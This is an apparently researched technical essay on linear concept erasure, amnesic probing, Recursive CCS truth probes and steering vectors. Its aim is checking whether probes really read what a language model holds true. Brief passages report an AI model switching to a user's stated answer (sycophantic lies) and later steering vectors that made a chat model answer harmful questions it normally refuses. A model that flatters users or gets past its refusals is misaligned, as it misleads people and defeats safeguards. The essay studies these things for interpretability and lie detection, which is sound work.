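*LEACE* (2023) explains why all these methods end up with the same direction. The paper proves that several conditions on labelled vectors are equivalent, including these three:

1. No linear predictor of the label has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
2. All classes have the same average vector.
3. Every entry of the vectors has zero covariance with the label.

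A convex loss is one whose graph never bends downwards, such as squared error or the logarithmic loss of logistic regression. For such a loss, the average loss over predictions with the same label is never lower than the loss of their average. Replacing each vector by the average of its class therefore never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. If the class averages are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every input, so its original loss was at least as high as that of a constant guess. If the class averages differ, some linear predictor beats the best constant guess on logarithmic loss.

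An edit of the form x′ = Px + b achieves linear erasure exactly when P sends the covariance between vectors and labels to zero. Mean projection always meets this condition because it makes the class averages equal. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had observed this in experiments but had not proved it.

Many edits meet this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least on average. With two classes it has a simple form. Let δ be the mean-difference direction and v the weights of the best linear regression. For vectors with an overall average of zero,

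x′ = x − δ(v·x)/(v·δ)

Mean projection and LEACE both move x along δ. Mean projection moves it by the component of x along δ, while LEACE moves it by an amount proportional to the output of the best predictor. In the two-entry example, LEACE subtracts (x₁ + 100x₂)/101 from each entry. The average squared change is 2.02 for LEACE and 2.51 for mean projection.

In that example, LEACE and the first round of the search both move the activations onto the line through the origin along (100, −1), where the classifier gives every point the same score. The search moves each point perpendicular to the line, which puts the average true statement at (0.99, −0.01), away from the average false one, and a new probe gets 84% accuracy. LEACE moves points along (1, 1), which puts both averages at the origin, and a new probe gets 50%.

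*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) shows that projections which guarantee linear erasure all remove the same subspace, and so differ only by an invertible linear map. A new linear classifier therefore makes the same predictions whichever of these projections was applied before training, if its loss is strictly convex and it is trained without regularisation.

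INLP doesn't meet the condition in general, and it removes more dimensions when there are more classes. *LEACE* reports a test on BERT with 18 part-of-speech categories. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common category. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions.

### How much the fall to 50% proves

The theorem guarantees part of Roger's result, because the best solution for a logistic regression probe trained on the same activations that supplied the averages is a constant, whatever the activations represent. Another commenter made this point with synthetic data in three dimensions, arguing that the result might be a fact about linear algebra rather than about language models or CCS. Roger agreed that the result isn't specific to neural networks, but said it doesn't hold in general, because a classifier stays accurate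 after such a removal on some datasets.

The theorem gives no guarantee for CCS, because the CCS loss is not convex and ignores the labels. After the removal, any direction CCS finds gives the same average output for true and false statements. Accuracy is then usually near 50%, but not always.

Suppose that after a removal, the output x along some direction is 0 for every false statement, while for true statements it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. The average for true statements is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for false ones. A probe that labels a statement true when x is above 0.5 is still right on 90% of true statements and all false ones, which is 95% overall if the two are equally common. But if x − 0.5 is used as the log-odds that a statement is true, the average log loss is 0.93, compared with 0.69 for always guessing 50%, because the probe's few mistakes are extreme.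 Convex losses such as log loss penalize confident mistakes heavily, whereas accuracy weights all mistakes equally.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues constructed sets of points in d dimensions and proved that, after any single projection, some linear classifier misclassifies at most m/d points, rounded up, where m is the size of the smaller class. With the 1,024 dimensions of UnifiedQA and 1,000 examples in the smaller class, this is at most one mistake. So data can have what Roger called ablation redundancy, at least when measured by accuracy.

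They also proposed a remedy based on the Tukey median, which is similar to Roger's suggestion that one would want something like the median. For any point, some plane through it splits the class's points most unevenly, and the Tukey median is the point where the smaller side of that split is largest. Projecting out the difference between the two classes' Tukey medians gives nearly the best guarantee that any single projection can offer. But the guarantee is weak in high dimensions, and exact Tukey medians take too much computation there, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues recommend the mean in practice. Roger's result for CCS suggests that the activations he studied don't have the extreme outliers that would let accuracy survive.

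*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of image embeddings that hospitals might share, identifies other limits to what equal averages guarantee. One is that they don't force the AUROC, which measures ranking, to 0.5. In the example with outliers it is 0.9. A probe fitted to the optimum on the same data gives a constant score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 and this check can't detect leakage.

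They also point out that the guarantee holds on the sample used to compute the averages and doesn't automatically extend to new data. The effect can be large when activations have many entries and labels are few. Suppose an activation has 1,024 entries, the total signal is 39.2 as in the twenty-entry example, and someone estimates the mean difference from 600 activations, half of them from true statements. Half of that difference estimates μ with an error variance of 1/600 in each entry, and the squared errors add up to about 1.7. The estimated direction is therefore slightly off, and projecting it out leaves about 1.6 of the 39.2. This is enough for a linear classifier to reach 90% accuracy on new data, although a probe trained on the same 600 activations couldn't find this remaining signal. A fair test of Roger's claim would estimate the averages on one large set of labelled statements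 and train the new probe on another.

Erasing a concept across a whole dataset can also leave information about it within subgroups. He et al. tested four vision models on 85 pairs of attributes from a dataset of celebrity photographs. After LEACE erased one attribute of a pair, information about it remained in all four models among images with the same value of the other attribute. In chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

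The same could happen with truth. Suppose that along some direction the true film reviews average 1 and the false ones −1, while for questions about cause and effect the signs are reversed. If the two datasets are the same size, the pooled averages are equal, and removing the pooled mean difference leaves this direction in place. A probe trained only on film reviews would still find it. This is a realistic concern because Ying and colleagues found truth directions in Llama 3.3 that work in one domain and fail in others.

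Burns read the fall to 50% as a sign that "there really is just functionally one truth-like feature", but the theorem undermines this inference. In the example with twenty independent noisy entries, any two of the single-entry probes agree on only about 85% of statements, because each makes its own mistakes. One removal still disables all of these different classifiers. Removing the mean difference would do the same to twenty unrelated features that happened to correlate with the label. Whether Roger's twenty probes amount to one feature depends on how often they agree, which the ablation doesn't measure.

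### The difference between CCS's own clusters

Mean projection needs labels, which are unavailable in a label-free search. In his comment on the post, Burns suggested getting around this by running CCS, using its answers to sort the statements into two clusters, and taking the difference between the cluster averages. He asked whether this would give a better direction.

In the twenty-entry example, suppose CCS has copied the first entry and is right on 92% of the statements. Among the statements it calls true, 92% are true and 8% are false, so each of the other nineteen entries averages 1.4 × (0.92 − 0.08), or about 1.17. The first entry averages 1.47, because CCS selected statements in which that entry was high. For the statements CCS calls false, the averages have the opposite signs. The difference between the two cluster means is therefore almost the same in every entry, like the true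 mean difference.

Projecting out the difference between the clusters' averages leaves the best possible linear classifier with 63% accuracy, while projecting out the copied entry instead leaves it almost perfect. A probe along the difference between the averages sorts the statements with hardly any errors, so the new clusters are almost exactly the true and the false statements. Projecting out the difference between the new clusters' averages lowers the accuracy to 50%.

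Mennen's formula gives nearly the same direction as the difference between the averages of the two clusters. If activations are jointly Gaussian, that difference is exactly a multiple of Σv, where v is the direction of the CCS probe. In the twenty-entry example, the activations form two clusters and so aren't jointly Gaussian, and projecting out Σv leaves a classifier with 75% accuracy instead of 63%. Both directions can be computed without labels.

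Whether accuracy survives a removal depends on what CCS has found. If its mistakes are unrelated to the activations, they shorten the difference between the clusters but don't change its direction, so projecting it out has the same effect as it would without the mistakes. Mistakes that correlate with another feature tilt the difference towards that feature. If the probe sorted COPA's answers by whether they describe something pleasant, as the first eigenvector in Schouten and Bloem's analysis did, the cluster difference would be the direction of pleasantness, and removing it would leave much of the information about truth in place.

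Nobody in the discussion under Roger's post reported trying the proposal, and there seems to be no published test of it. The closest published work is the original CCS paper, where Burns and colleagues found that the differences x⁺ − x⁻ often form well-separated clusters for the two answers, and that CCS needs little data. Both findings make the proposal more plausible, since the averages of clean clusters are easy to estimate. But Burns and colleagues used the clusters to answer questions, and did not project out the direction between the clusters and search again.

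Schouten and Bloem tried to use their eigenvalue version of CCS to separate directions for reading from directions for intervening. They started from two objectives, one based on the consistency of the pairs and the other on the displacement between their halves, but both gave the same solution because the version based on differences in variance forces the two directions to be identical. The cluster difference doesn't have this restriction. It could be tested using only the activations Roger already used, by computing the direction from CCS's answers on one set of questions, projecting it out, and comparing a new probe's accuracy with the 91% that remained after he removed the CCS direction itself.

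## Whether the model uses the directions: amnesic probing and refitted probes

An accurate probe shows that someone can read a property from a model's activations, but not that the model reads it there to compute its output. The later layers of UnifiedQA might use one of Roger's twenty directions, a mixture of several, or none. Probe accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so researchers change the activations and measure how the model's output changes.

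### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether a model relies on a property. They reasoned that erasing a property the model uses for a task should make it worse at the task, so a property contributes little if erasing it changes almost nothing. For each of six grammatical properties, they ran INLP on BERT's last-layer activations until a new classifier's accuracy came within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the projected activations.

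Accuracy can also drop for reasons unrelated to the property, so amnesic probing includes two controls. One removes the same number of random directions to measure the damage from shrinking the space. The other restores the property by attaching a short vector for the property's correct label to each projected activation and retraining the final prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property can explain the drop.

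The table gives results for a setting in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. BERT predicted the word correctly 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Word prediction after INLP | After random removal | After restoring the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role in the sentence | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
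| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that a readable property can go unused. A probe detects the start of a phrase far better than guessing does, yet word prediction got slightly better after that information was removed. The result was different when Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's own training. Accuracy started at 57.7%, and erasing the information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions.

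Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with the drop in word prediction across the six properties (p = 0.871). But raw accuracy doesn't account for how easy each property is to guess. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy in the table, but guessing already gets 86.1%. When the properties are ranked by how far the probe exceeds guessing, the rank correlation with the drop is 0.77. With only six properties, neither correlation establishes much, but the phrase-boundary result supports the argument without them.

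After INLP removed coarse part-of-speech information, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final" in some sentences. In a sample of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of noun or verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982. A model that had lost part-of-speech information should make this kind of mistake. An equivalent result for truth would be a model that coherently affirms false statements, rather than one whose output becomes garbled.

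Later layers can rebuild a property that was removed at an earlier layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse part of speech after one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, new probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. After removals at higher layers, they lost 17 to 46. INLP leaves some nonlinear information about the property, which a later layer can make linear again.

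### Removing too much

The first row of the table is hard to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves little information for any task, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Restoring the property also didn't bring accuracy back.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the test with INLP and the two one-step linear erasure methods. The bracketed figures in the table are for removing the same number of random directions.

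| Method | Grammatical role | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In two of the three cases, random removal hurt BERT more than INLP did, so by the test's own rule INLP gave no evidence that BERT uses the property. For these two properties, this rerun of INLP removed 779 and 765 directions, counting one per class in every round even where directions overlap, so it erased nearly the whole space. Mean projection needed only 41 and 45 directions, and removing that many random directions barely hurt BERT. Removing each property still hurt BERT, but much less than the original figures implied. Removing grammatical roles lowered its score by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and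 7 with LEACE.

Truth has two classes, so mean projection removes only one direction. Removing one random direction out of 1,024 as a control would barely affect the model, so a drop in performance after mean projection would be much easier to attribute to the removed direction than a drop after a hundred rounds of INLP.

### A fresh probe after the ablation

Many studies skip INLP and project out only one probe's direction, assuming that this removes the property from the layer. Jiang tested this assumption with a refit check, training a fresh probe on the ablated activations.

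Jiang trained small four-layer networks, with 128 entries per activation, on three artificial tasks. In the first, the network tracks whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. In the second, it tracks which of six possible orders three objects are in after repeated shuffles. In the third, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang trained each of five architectures, including the transformer, four times on each task, for a total of 60 networks.

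The refitted probe recovered its original accuracy for every combination of task and architecture that Jiang checked. In one transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 both originally and after refitting. Accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its starting value in 58 of the 60 networks. These results reproduce, with labels on other tasks, the small drop from 92% to 91% that Roger saw between his first two rounds.

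Jiang's explanation matches the one Mennen gave Roger. Suppose two entries both hold the answer and the probe copies the first. Projecting out the first entry leaves the second for a new probe to read. The model then fails if its later layers read the first entry, but is unaffected if they read the second. The answer is still available in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the model needs it.

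To remove the property thoroughly, Jiang ran INLP until no linear probe beat chance or until it had removed 100 directions, and then deleted all of these directions inside the running network. For five of the combinations, the table shows the share of its above-chance accuracy that the network lost, where 1 means the network fell to chance.

| Task and model | Directions removed | Fresh probe afterwards (chance) | Cost | Cost of random removal |
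|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Odd or even, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Shuffling, transformer | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Odd or even, Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.54 (0.50) | 0.71 | 0.02 |

On the first two tasks, removing the targeted subspace caused a drop in performance of between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size caused a drop of no more than 0.039. Removing a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%, so a nearly harmless one-direction ablation is no evidence that a network can do without the property. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions was also destructive. The gap was clearer for the transformer when only 32 directions were removed, with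 a drop of 0.83 for the targeted directions and 0.04 for random ones.

The LSTM row doesn't fit Jiang's reading of these drops in performance as a test of necessity. A fresh probe could still tell odd from even 86% of the time, but the network had lost almost all of its performance. Since the answer was still available in the layer, the network failed because the removal disturbed directions that its later computation relied on. Jiang raises the same objection against single-direction ablation. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least one network hit the limit of 100 directions before the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

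The opposite mismatch occurred once. In one Mamba network, removing 23 directions with INLP brought the probe down to 0.514, but the network still solved the task. It may have used information that no linear probe can read, or information at other positions.

Jiang's larger models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, have 768 entries per activation. They were fine-tuned on the artificial tasks with new input and output layers, so their results don't show how a language model processes language. With a limit of 256 directions, INLP reduced probe accuracy to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. A wider activation encodes the same answer in more directions, so the answer is harder to erase. UnifiedQA's activations are even wider.

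The refit check carries over to current language models, at least for a property other than truth. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed directions associated with the language of a text. The original classifier's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% in three models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, but a retrained classifier stayed above 99.7% in every setting.

### Directions that turn "yes" into "no"

Amnesic probing starts from a probe and tests whether the model uses the probe's direction. One can also start from the behaviour and search for directions that change it. *From Directions to Cones* did this for truth in five models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

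The prompt asks the model to answer "Yes" or "No" according to whether a short statement is true. The search looks for orthogonal unit vectors v that make three quantities small:

1. After adding v to the activations for a false statement, the negative log-probability of "Yes".
2. After projecting out v for a true statement, the negative log-probability of "No".
3. With v applied to unrelated instructions, the change in the model's next 30 tokens.

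The result is a cone. The researchers tested it by drawing 64 random mixtures of its vectors, projecting each one out of every layer, and counting how often a correct answer became incorrect.

| Directions in the cone | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 45.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 53.7% | 67.2% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
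| 4 | 43.1% | 78.9% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 27.1% | 65.3% | 100% | 97.3% | 100% |

In the three larger models, many different directions in a space of up to five dimensions control the answer. In the two smaller models, the effect breaks down as the cone grows, and the erratic rate for Qwen 3B suggests that the search sometimes failed. The interventions barely changed the models' responses to ordinary instructions.

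These directions may control the word "yes" rather than truth. Every quantity in the search concerns the choice between "Yes" and "No", and the correct answer for a true statement is always "Yes". A direction that represents agreement, regardless of whether the model judges the statement true, would satisfy the search equally well. The researchers tried "true" and "false" as answer words and found little difference. When they let the model answer freely, it sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein". This rules out a direction tied to one English token, but not one that represents agreement, since "Sí" and "true" also express agreement.

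A reversed question would distinguish a direction for agreement from the model's knowledge of the fact. Asked whether "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is false, a model should say "No". Projecting out a direction for agreement should leave that answer unchanged, while removing the model's knowledge of the fact should disrupt it. The paper reports no such test.

The paper also overstates how different the new directions are from the mean-difference direction. Only the first vector of each cone overlaps with it, and the others have a cosine similarity of about 10⁻⁹. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the width of Gemma 9B, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. A value near 10⁻⁹ is zero up to rounding error, so the procedure almost certainly forced these vectors to be orthogonal to the mean difference. Their low similarity is therefore not evidence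 about how the model stores truth, though it is still notable that the search found effective directions under that constraint.

### Eight hundred ways to write code

A search for orthogonal steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, can run much longer than five rounds. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) started with a vector that, when added at layer 8, made a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, answer every question in Python. He then trained a second vector, orthogonal to the first, to produce the same activations at layer 16, then a third orthogonal to both, and so on. The model's activations have 2,048 entries, so the search can run for at most 2,048 rounds.

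Most of the vectors up to the 800s made the model write code, though a few of the later ones made it use other programming languages. After roughly a thousand, most led to refusals or to answers to harmful questions that the model would normally decline. Roger noticed the similarity to his own experiment and suggested in a comment that each vector might contain a small part of one true "code" direction d.

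Geometry limits that explanation. For any direction d, the squared cosine similarities between d and a set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1. If 800 vectors share that total equally, each has a cosine similarity with d of at most 1/√800, or 0.035. A random vector in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of 0.022 with d, and about one in twenty exceeds 0.035. If only the component along d mattered, about one in twenty random vectors of the same length should also make the model write code. That seems unlikely, although Jacob G-W didn't report trying it.

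Averages of the vectors gave stronger evidence against the idea. Averaging preserves the vectors' mean component along d, so if the idea were right, the average should steer equally well. But steering with the average of the first twenty produced an ordinary refusal, the average of three produced a harmful answer, and the average of two produced code only some of the time. Roger acknowledged that this contradicts a purely linear account.

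The averages also failed because they were too short. The later vectors had a length of about 20, against 7 for the original, and stopped working when Jacob G-W shortened them to 7. Averaging n orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by √n, so the average of twenty has a length of about 4.5. After a reader pointed this out, he multiplied the averages by √n and the model wrote code again. Rescaled averages of vectors for other behaviours worked less reliably. For example, averages of vectors that had made the model pose science problems sometimes produced harmful answers instead.

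A mixture of two accurate probes stays fairly accurate, and shortening its vector changes none of its answers. Mixing or shortening steering vectors may not preserve their effect, because they pass through many nonlinear layers, which may respond only when a vector is long enough. Roger's claim that probes from his loop combine well is therefore not evidence that adding their directions together would steer the model, and the failed averages are not evidence against his claim.

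The later vectors are also so long that they may push the activations to values the model never produces by itself. Jacob G-W considered this and noted that the vectors worked on prompts other than the one he trained them on. But a vector can reliably change behaviour without being a direction the model normally uses.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that a model's behaviour doesn't uniquely determine a steering vector. Let J be the matrix that gives the first-order change in the model's output for a small change in its activations. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect, so we can't tell them apart from the outputs. The mathematics is sound wherever such a v₀ exists.

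Their experiments are less persuasive. They added random orthogonal vectors of length one to steering vectors for five traits in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and found that the outputs scored about the same. For truthfulness, the average difference was 0.09 standard deviations in both models. This shows that a small random addition does no harm, but not that an orthogonal vector steers the model by itself. They also compared steering vectors from two methods, which had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32 and similar effects. The effects would also be similar if neither method's vectors did much.

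### A test for Recursive CCS

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model uses the directions that Recursive CCS finds. Such a test would first need a behaviour that depends on whether the statement is true. Contrast pairs make this difficult because they already contain an answer, so the model doesn't have to produce one at the token where CCS reads the activation. One could add a follow-up question, such as whether the proposed answer is correct, and measure the reply.

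The intervention also has to reach the activations that the reply depends on. UnifiedQA's decoder receives the activations of every token in the question, so projecting out a direction at the last token alone would leave the others unchanged. In GPT-J, an ablation at the last layer can affect only the next token. Jiang found that removing a probe's direction does the most damage at a different layer from the one where the probe works best. In Pythia-160M on the bracket task, the probe worked best at layer 11 but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7, so a test at Roger's layer alone might miss the effect. If the search rescaled each entry first, the probe's weights have to be converted back to the original scale to give the direction to remove.

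If removing all twenty directions together didn't change the model's answers, that would prove little. The twentieth probe was still nearly as accurate as the first, so a refitted probe would still be able to read truth after the removal. The experiment should therefore include a condition that removes the mean-difference direction. Removing that direction left CCS and a supervised probe at about 50% accuracy, so a model that kept answering correctly afterwards would be using something those probes can't read.

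But the twenty directions also raise the question of which ones the model uses. Jiang's objection matters less here, because it concerns whether the model needs the information. If truth again lies in twenty noisy entries, each giving 92% accuracy on its own, one model could average all the entries while another copies the first.

| What the model reads | Accuracy before | One entry removed | All entries but one removed |
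|---|---|---|---|
| The average of all twenty | Almost 100% | Almost 100%, whichever entry goes | 92%, whichever entry stays |
| Only the first entry | 92% | 50% if the first goes, otherwise 92% | 92% if the first stays, otherwise 50% |

Removing one direction at a time would make the first model appear to use none of them, although keeping only one at a time shows that it uses them all. A test of Recursive CCS would need to do both.

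Projecting out a direction may also push an activation outside its normal range, and swapping components avoids this. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which argues that probes trained without regularisation favour features the model doesn't use, does this with birth years in Llama 2. It replaces the component of one person's activation along a direction with the component from another person's, and checks whether the model's predicted decade moves towards the second person's. For truth, one would replace the activation x of a true statement with x + (x′·w − x·w)w, where x′ is the activation of a false statement, and see whether the model's verdict changes.

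The random control would be too easy to pass. Removing twenty random directions out of 1,024 removes on average only 2% of the squared length of any given signal, so it would look harmless whatever the model used. Jiang's control for single directions is stricter, because it picks random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction. Another useful control is to ablate a direction that failed validation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) does this to check that the procedure doesn't change behaviour regardless of which direction is removed. It also projects out the ablated direction at three points in every layer, so that later layers can't write it back.

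Finally, the score should distinguish truth from agreement, for instance by including reversed questions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) avoids "yes" and "no" by comparing the log-likelihood of the correct answer with that of the most likely wrong one on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The result may also depend on where in a conversation one measures it, since Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention can have opposite effects at different points.

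The closest published work uses supervised probes or a single direction from CCS. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) found that within one attention head, a second truth probe orthogonal to the first still beat chance. According to Schouten and colleagues, that work also made a model's answers more truthful by shifting activations along single directions, some of them from CCS. Chen and colleagues steered with up to six orthogonal supervised directions at once. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose with each one, from 20.7% to 24.2%, but their score for truthful and informative answers peaked at three. Each added direction also moved the model's output further from its original distribution, so some of the gain may come from a stronger intervention rather than from the later directions specifically.

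## What the redundancy implies for the size of the candidate set

A label-free search is useful only if someone can pick the right probe from all those that meet its criteria. Burns expected this to be easy, while Roger took his twenty accurate rounds of search as a sign that it would be hard. They disagreed partly because Roger counted directions and Burns counted ways of sorting statements into true and false.

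### Four bits or twenty

Picking one of twenty directions takes log₂20 bits, or about 4.3. If those directions were the whole candidate set, the result would fit easily within what Burns expected, since he allowed for up to ten bits in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022).

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger argued for a larger candidate set, because sums of accurate probes are often accurate too. If each of the 20 directions can have a weight of 0 or 1, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and singling one out takes 20 bits. This candidate set is about a thousand times as large as the one Burns had allowed for.

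The number of combinations depends on the choice of weights. Weights of 0, 1 and 2 would give about 3.5 billion combinations, or nearly 32 bits. The figure of 20 bits therefore measures how finely one describes a direction in a 20-dimensional space, which may have little to do with how many beliefs a model could hold.

Still, Roger had a good reason to include combinations. Suppose the model's beliefs lie along a direction b that partly overlaps with the first direction the search found. Every later direction must be orthogonal to the first, so no later round can return b. At best, a later round returns what remains of b after removing the overlap, and b can be recovered only as a weighted sum of the directions found. The right probe could therefore be missing from the list of twenty even though the list contains everything needed to build it.

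But most combinations may give nearly the same answers. In the earlier example with twenty independently noisy entries, a probe that copies one entry is right on 92% of statements, and a probe that averages five or more is right on at least 99.9%. Only 6,196 of the 1,048,576 combinations use fewer than five entries. Any two of the others, which make up over 99% of the candidates, therefore disagree on at most 0.2% of statements, so for most purposes they can be counted as one candidate.

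### One feature, many planes

Burns made a similar point in his comment on Roger's post, asking how many of the directions were "functionally equivalent", meaning that they sort statements into the same two groups. He guessed that many planes separate a cluster of true statements from a cluster of false ones. If so, twenty orthogonal probes might all read the same feature.

Fry and colleagues plotted activations of a small T5 model on a dataset of yes-or-no questions and found that the plane where the CCS probe outputs 0.5 did not cleanly separate true statements from false ones. The probe doesn't need this separation, because its answer depends only on the sign of w·(x⁺ − x⁻). Burns's argument works if applied instead to the differences x⁺ − x⁻, which often formed clusters in his original paper.

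The angle between two probes is also a poor guide to how often they agree. In the tests by Fry and colleagues, a probe along the top principal component of the differences averaged 73% accuracy and CCS averaged 71%, but the cosine similarity between their directions was 0.17. CCS probes had an average similarity of 0.78 with one another. Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of the same two methods on other models and found that, in every case, they agreed more often than they would have if their errors were independent. These results suggest that probes can be far apart in angle and still give similar answers, although neither group measured both angle and agreement on the same probes.

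Some evidence points the other way. On one attention head of LLaMA, Chen and colleagues found that supervised probes with less overlap generally identified fewer true answers in common. Fry and colleagues left pairwise agreement to future work, and nobody seems to have published it for Roger's twenty probes.

### How often the probes could disagree

The first two probes reached 92% and 91% accuracy on UnifiedQA, which limits how often they can disagree. Two probes disagree on a yes-or-no question when exactly one of them is wrong. If the second probe is wrong wherever the first one is, they disagree on 1% of questions. If they are never wrong together, they disagree on 8% + 9% = 17%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 0.92 × 0.09 + 0.08 × 0.91, or 15.6%.

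The twenty probes must make many of the same mistakes, because if their errors were independent, the probes would be almost perfect when combined. Supervised probes are less accurate than that. Fry and colleagues report that theirs averaged 88% in UnifiedQA's encoder and 91% in its decoder over five datasets. Some of those datasets may be harder than Roger's, and a supervised probe with few training examples falls short of the best possible one, but these two factors explain far too little of the gap to make independent errors likely.

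A simple model gives an idea of how many. Suppose each probe outputs 1.4 plus noise for true statements and −1.4 plus noise for false ones. The noise has a variance of 1, and a share ρ of that variance is common to all twenty probes. The noise in their average then has a variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/20. The table shows how the accuracy of the average relates to the disagreement between any two probes.

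| Accuracy of the average of all twenty | Shared part of the noise (ρ) | Two probes disagree on |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 100% | 0 | 15% |
| 98% | 0.44 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.71 | 9% |
| 93% | 0.89 | 5% |
| 92% | 1 | 0% |

The table is relevant to the discussion under Roger's post about whether an ensemble of all twenty probes would beat the best one. If, for example, supervised probes on his datasets reached 95% accuracy and the ensemble could do no better, the ensemble would gain at most about three points over a single probe, and any two probes would disagree on at most about 9% of questions.

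### What a label can settle

If two probes disagree on a share q of questions, the chance that n randomly chosen questions include at least one disagreement is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table gives the smallest n for which this chance is at least 95%.

| Share of questions on which the probes disagree | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 9% | 32 |
| 15.6% | 18 |

A single labelled disagreement between two probes rarely shows which is more accurate. If one probe is 92% accurate, the other is 91% accurate, and their errors are independent, the better probe is right in only 53% of their disagreements, so distinguishing them reliably would take thousands of labels. If they disagree on only 1% of questions, the better probe is right in every disagreement, and one labelled disagreement is enough to favour it.

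One can reduce the number of labels needed by running all the candidates on a large set of unlabelled questions and asking people to label only the questions on which the candidates disagree. If each label eliminated half of the remaining candidates, five labels would be enough to single out one of twenty directions, and twenty labels would be enough for a million combinations. The bit counts give this minimum number of labels, assuming that the right candidate never errs and that there are questions that split the remaining candidates evenly. Real probes do err, so one would need several times as many labels, but even a few hundred would take little work to collect.

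So Roger's 20 bits would not be much of an obstacle if labels could identify the right probe. But a label records what people take to be true, and the search was meant to find what the model represents as true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a statement that the city of Bissau is in Congo. This is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for classifying it. Scoring probes by this label would rank one that happened to answer "false" above one that accurately indicated that the model had no information.

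### Questions that nobody can check

Labels can't distinguish two candidates that agree on every question people can answer, such as "this is true" and "a well-informed person would say this is true." Likewise, even if the twenty probes agreed on 99% of film reviews, that would be little evidence that they agree on other kinds of questions.

Ying and colleagues show how quickly agreement can break down, in a case where the answers are known. They trained a probe on Llama 3.3 for each of five domains of statements, and each probe worked well on the other four domains. They then built a dataset of sycophantic answers by asking the model science and mathematics questions, then asking again after adding a biography of a user with relevant expertise and a stated answer. An answer counted as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. The same probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies,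 hardly better than chance. Training on a single domain did not find a general direction, although joint training had shown that such directions exist.

They also found a better measure of similarity than the ordinary angle. For two probes with weights w and v, and a covariance matrix Σ of the activations from the test questions, it is

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

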